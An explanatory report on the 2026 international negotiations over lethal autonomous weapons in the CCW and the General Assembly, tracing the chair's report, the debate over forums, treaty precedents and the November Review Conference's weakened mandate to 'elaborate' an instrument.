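When in den Bosch presented the Group's report to the committee preparing the Review Conference, he called the agreed elements "a monumental result" and the consensus "evidence of the continuing value" of the CCW, according to the United Nations transcript. This time he did not mention a breakaway treaty. The agreement showed that the parties could still agree on a substantive text. It was weaker evidence that they could agree on a treaty, because they had left the legal form open and in den Bosch said that their differences "have not disappeared".

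In March he had not planned to include recommendations in the report, but the final version had two. The Group asked the Review Conference to endorse the elements and to decide by consensus how "the future work of the Group" might proceed. The second recommendation implied that work would continue in Geneva, but this was the Group's collective position. In den Bosch added only that the next step was "in the hands of the High Contracting Parties".

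Russia's delegate, who spoke soon afterwards, said that discussing LAWS in other forums would be "counterproductive". In den Bosch had never said that. He also had not endorsed negotiations in the Assembly or said what states should do if the CCW remained blocked. His arguments all favour Geneva as the first choice, but almost anyone chairing the Group would have made them, so they are weak evidence of his personal view.

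In den Bosch distinguished his role as Chair from his national one to the end, offering the incoming committee chair his support both "as outgoing Chair of the GGE and in my national capacity". He attended the Review Conference in November, where NPO Radio 1's *Worden de 'killer robots' van Palantir in toom gehouden* (2026) introduced him as the Netherlands' disarmament ambassador. He does not appear to have published any comment on the conference's outcome.

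## Which forum should produce the instrument, and what did 2026 show?

The main argument for the CCW is that the military powers belong to it. Supporters of the General Assembly, or of a separate conference of willing states, mainly argue that either could adopt a treaty despite those powers' objections. A treaty on autonomous weapons would ideally have both advantages, but no existing forum offers them together.

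In 2026 the CCW's parties agreed on a description of these weapons and a set of draft elements, then failed to agree on negotiating a treaty from them. That failure weakens the case for using the CCW to make binding rules, but it offers little evidence that Russia or the United States would join rules made elsewhere.

### The case for going outside the CCW

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots have argued that a General Assembly process would include every state, would stop one government from blocking the rest, and could cover human rights and ethics as well as the law of war.

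The point about blocking has the most evidence. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons*, quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement". Anyone willing to withhold agreement therefore gains outsized bargaining power. The parties adopted their most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003.

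However, Russia and the United States could lose such a vote and go on building the weapons. A wider scope would also give governments more to disagree about, because it would include rules on policing and human rights.

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had not given up on the CCW in 2026. Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the September text was enough to start negotiations from, and urged the Review Conference to order them. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year deadline and said a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources". Both organisations seem to favour whichever forum can deliver a treaty.

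Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, was less patient. Just before the Review Conference, she said she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States accepted legal limits in the CCW. According to Løvold, she urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions.

### The case for the CCW

At the New York consultations in May 2025, Australia read out a statement on behalf of 21 states, backing the CCW as the forum. Robert in den Bosch makes the best argument for that position, which is about having the military powers take part. A protocol on autonomous weapons would also fit the CCW's structure, as its sixth protocol.

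Russia also supports the CCW as a forum, but wants much less from it. Løvold notes that Russia and the United States have both said they prefer open-ended "discussions" to negotiations, and voluntary "guidelines" to a protocol. A government that wants no new binding rules has good reason to favour a forum where it can block them. Russia's support for the CCW is therefore poor evidence that Russia would accept a treaty made there.

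### One vote under two decision rules

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Abstentions do not count as votes under the Assembly's rules, so 98 percent of the votes cast were in favor. If all 15 abstainers had voted no, the resolution would still have passed by 166 to 18.

If the same governments had taken the same positions in Geneva, an objection from either Russia or Belarus would have been enough to stop the decision, because both are parties to the CCW. North Korea's opposition would not have mattered, because it has not joined the CCW, and neither would the abstentions, because consensus requires only that nobody formally objects. At least 40 of the 166 supporters would have had no say, because the CCW has only 128 parties, including Russia and Belarus.

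The comparison exaggerates the difference in one respect. Russia voted against the Assembly's resolutions on LAWS but still joined the consensus on the GGE's report in September 2026. In a consensus forum, opponents can weaken a text in negotiations until they can accept it, so they block fewer decisions than their votes in New York would suggest, but the resulting decisions are weaker.

### What earlier treaties show

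In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on landmines but did not ban antipersonnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban, which they finished in 1997. Norway began a similar process on cluster munitions after the CCW's 2006 Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations, and states adopted the resulting treaty in 2008.

Russia, the United States and China stayed out of both treaties. Russia has since used both kinds of weapon in Ukraine, and the United States has supplied both to Ukrainian forces. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine ban, citing the threat from Russia. The treaties still bind most of the world's governments, which is more than the CCW achieved on either weapon. But they did not stop the powers outside them, and an arms race in autonomous weapons would be largely among those same powers.

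The Arms Trade Treaty, which went to an Assembly vote after consensus failed, is a different kind of precedent because the contested vote did not permanently settle which powers would stay out. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States voted yes and signed, then announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

States could not simply repeat this manoeuvre for autonomous weapons in 2026, because the GGE had produced only elements of an instrument, whereas supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty had a finished text to put to the vote.

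### Negotiating "within the CCW"

Brazil and its partners wanted to negotiate a treaty in Geneva. Their September 2025 statement called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and specified that these should take place "within the CCW". The group had grown from 42 states to 47 by September 2026. Including individual statements and one from the African Group, Automated Decision Research counted 76 supporting states, 70 of them CCW parties, which is more than half of all CCW parties.

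However, a majority cannot force a decision in the CCW. These states also endorsed versions of the text that were under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the changes made in the final week, so the count does not measure how many were content with what the Group adopted.

The Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, took a position close to Brazil's. They had first appealed together in October 2023 for a binding instrument by 2026. On 25 August 2026, with four months left, they appealed again and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Their main concern was getting a treaty quickly, and they said the GGE's work in Geneva formed "an ideal basis" for negotiations.

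### What survived in September

The most important thing the GGE kept was an agreed characterisation of LAWS, in paragraph 25 of its report. The ICRC (2026) had asked the parties in August not to weaken or narrow this paragraph, because all the other provisions depend on it.

The Group described such a system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be able to find, choose and lethally attack a target without intervention by its human operator. Robert in den Bosch had written "functionally integrated combination" in the December 2025 draft. He told delegates that the new phrase meant the same thing and avoided terms they might understand differently.

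The legal scholar Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Sari argues that the old wording covered a component only if the weapon needed it to work. It would have excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" is looser, so equipment that is not itself a weapon might count as part of one in a network where different sensors and computers find and confirm targets at different moments. States might then have to include that equipment in the legal reviews of new weapons required by Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war.

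So the compromise may have widened the characterisation, which is surprising from governments resisting new rules. But it also made the boundary vaguer, and Sari expects the unresolved questions to return in any negotiations.

American and Russian delegates deleted or diluted other parts of the text that had wide support, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). "It was death by a thousand paper cuts," a person familiar with the talks told The Washington Post. The losses included a paragraph partly about manufacturing, which Robert in den Bosch removed the day before adoption. Human Rights Watch complained that the final report did not reflect all the Group's progress, but thought the text could still support negotiations. Because it had reason to be critical, its view is fairly good evidence that something of substance remained.

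### The proposals for November

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due that year. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair one of the Review Conference's main committees, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028, also ending in a draft protocol.

Six days later 163 states in the First Committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Most governments asked for the negotiations to take place in Geneva, even though they were meeting in New York, where Russia and the United States could not block them.

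### The dispute over observers

The parties had to agree on an agenda before they could discuss any of this. Two smaller CCW meetings, on 12 and 13 November, had ended without adopting one. Russia wanted observer organisations to speak only in a single slot at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". Under its proposal, the whole slot would end if any party complained of a breach.

Russia's target was the European Union, an observer that had often used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. Ireland said the conditions amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States also objected to them, according to Løvold. Arete News reported that Russia also blocked the Review Conference's agenda on 16 November.

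The quarrel had almost nothing to do with autonomous weapons. It shows that the consensus rule lets a party hold up one subject because of a grievance about another, a drawback that is easy to miss when looking only at the arguments over a treaty.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Over the next two days, the parties repeatedly cut back the proposed mandate in closed meetings. Løvold (2026) gives the successive versions in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

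| When | What the mandate would have asked for |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
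| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | To "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | To "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

By 2:00, the supporters of a treaty had already given up its binding force, but Russia still refused, reportedly because its delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Accounts of who was responsible differ somewhat. Stanciuc names Russia, whereas a Swissinfo report that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* names the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate. Both countries probably helped weaken the text, but the objections in the last hours came from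 Russia.

On 21 November, countries decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and to continue talks until 2028. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". He expected the work to establish which weapons IHL forbids and which lawful ones states can regulate, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). This is the two-tier approach many states had supported in 2024, although the words "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

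### A step forward or a missed mandate?

The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward". Switzerland had chaired the conference and had reason to describe it favourably, but the claim has some basis. In 2023 the parties had asked the GGE only for elements of an instrument, and now they wanted the instrument itself. Russia and the United States both accepted this change.

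Campaigners compared the decision with the protocol mandate under discussion at the start of the week. Stop Killer Robots called the decision "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called it "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". The ICRC had also wanted a mandate to negotiate binding rules quickly, but did not get one.

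The critics have the better case on the most important question, the instrument's legal form. The parties left it open in 2023 so that work could begin, and left it open again in 2026. A state that opposes binding rules can now take part in the drafting until 2028 and then refuse to adopt the result as a protocol.

The drafting could still help states that want a treaty. If the GGE produces a complete text, those states could take it to the General Assembly, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did in 2013. But two more years of bargaining under the consensus rule could leave the text too weak to be worth taking there.

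Belgium warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would badly damage confidence in the CCW, and Løvold concluded in November that states serious about protecting people would have to look elsewhere. A process outside the CCW would need a government to lead it, as Canada did on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions. By early December, no government appears to have publicly offered to lead one, or to have proposed negotiations in the General Assembly.
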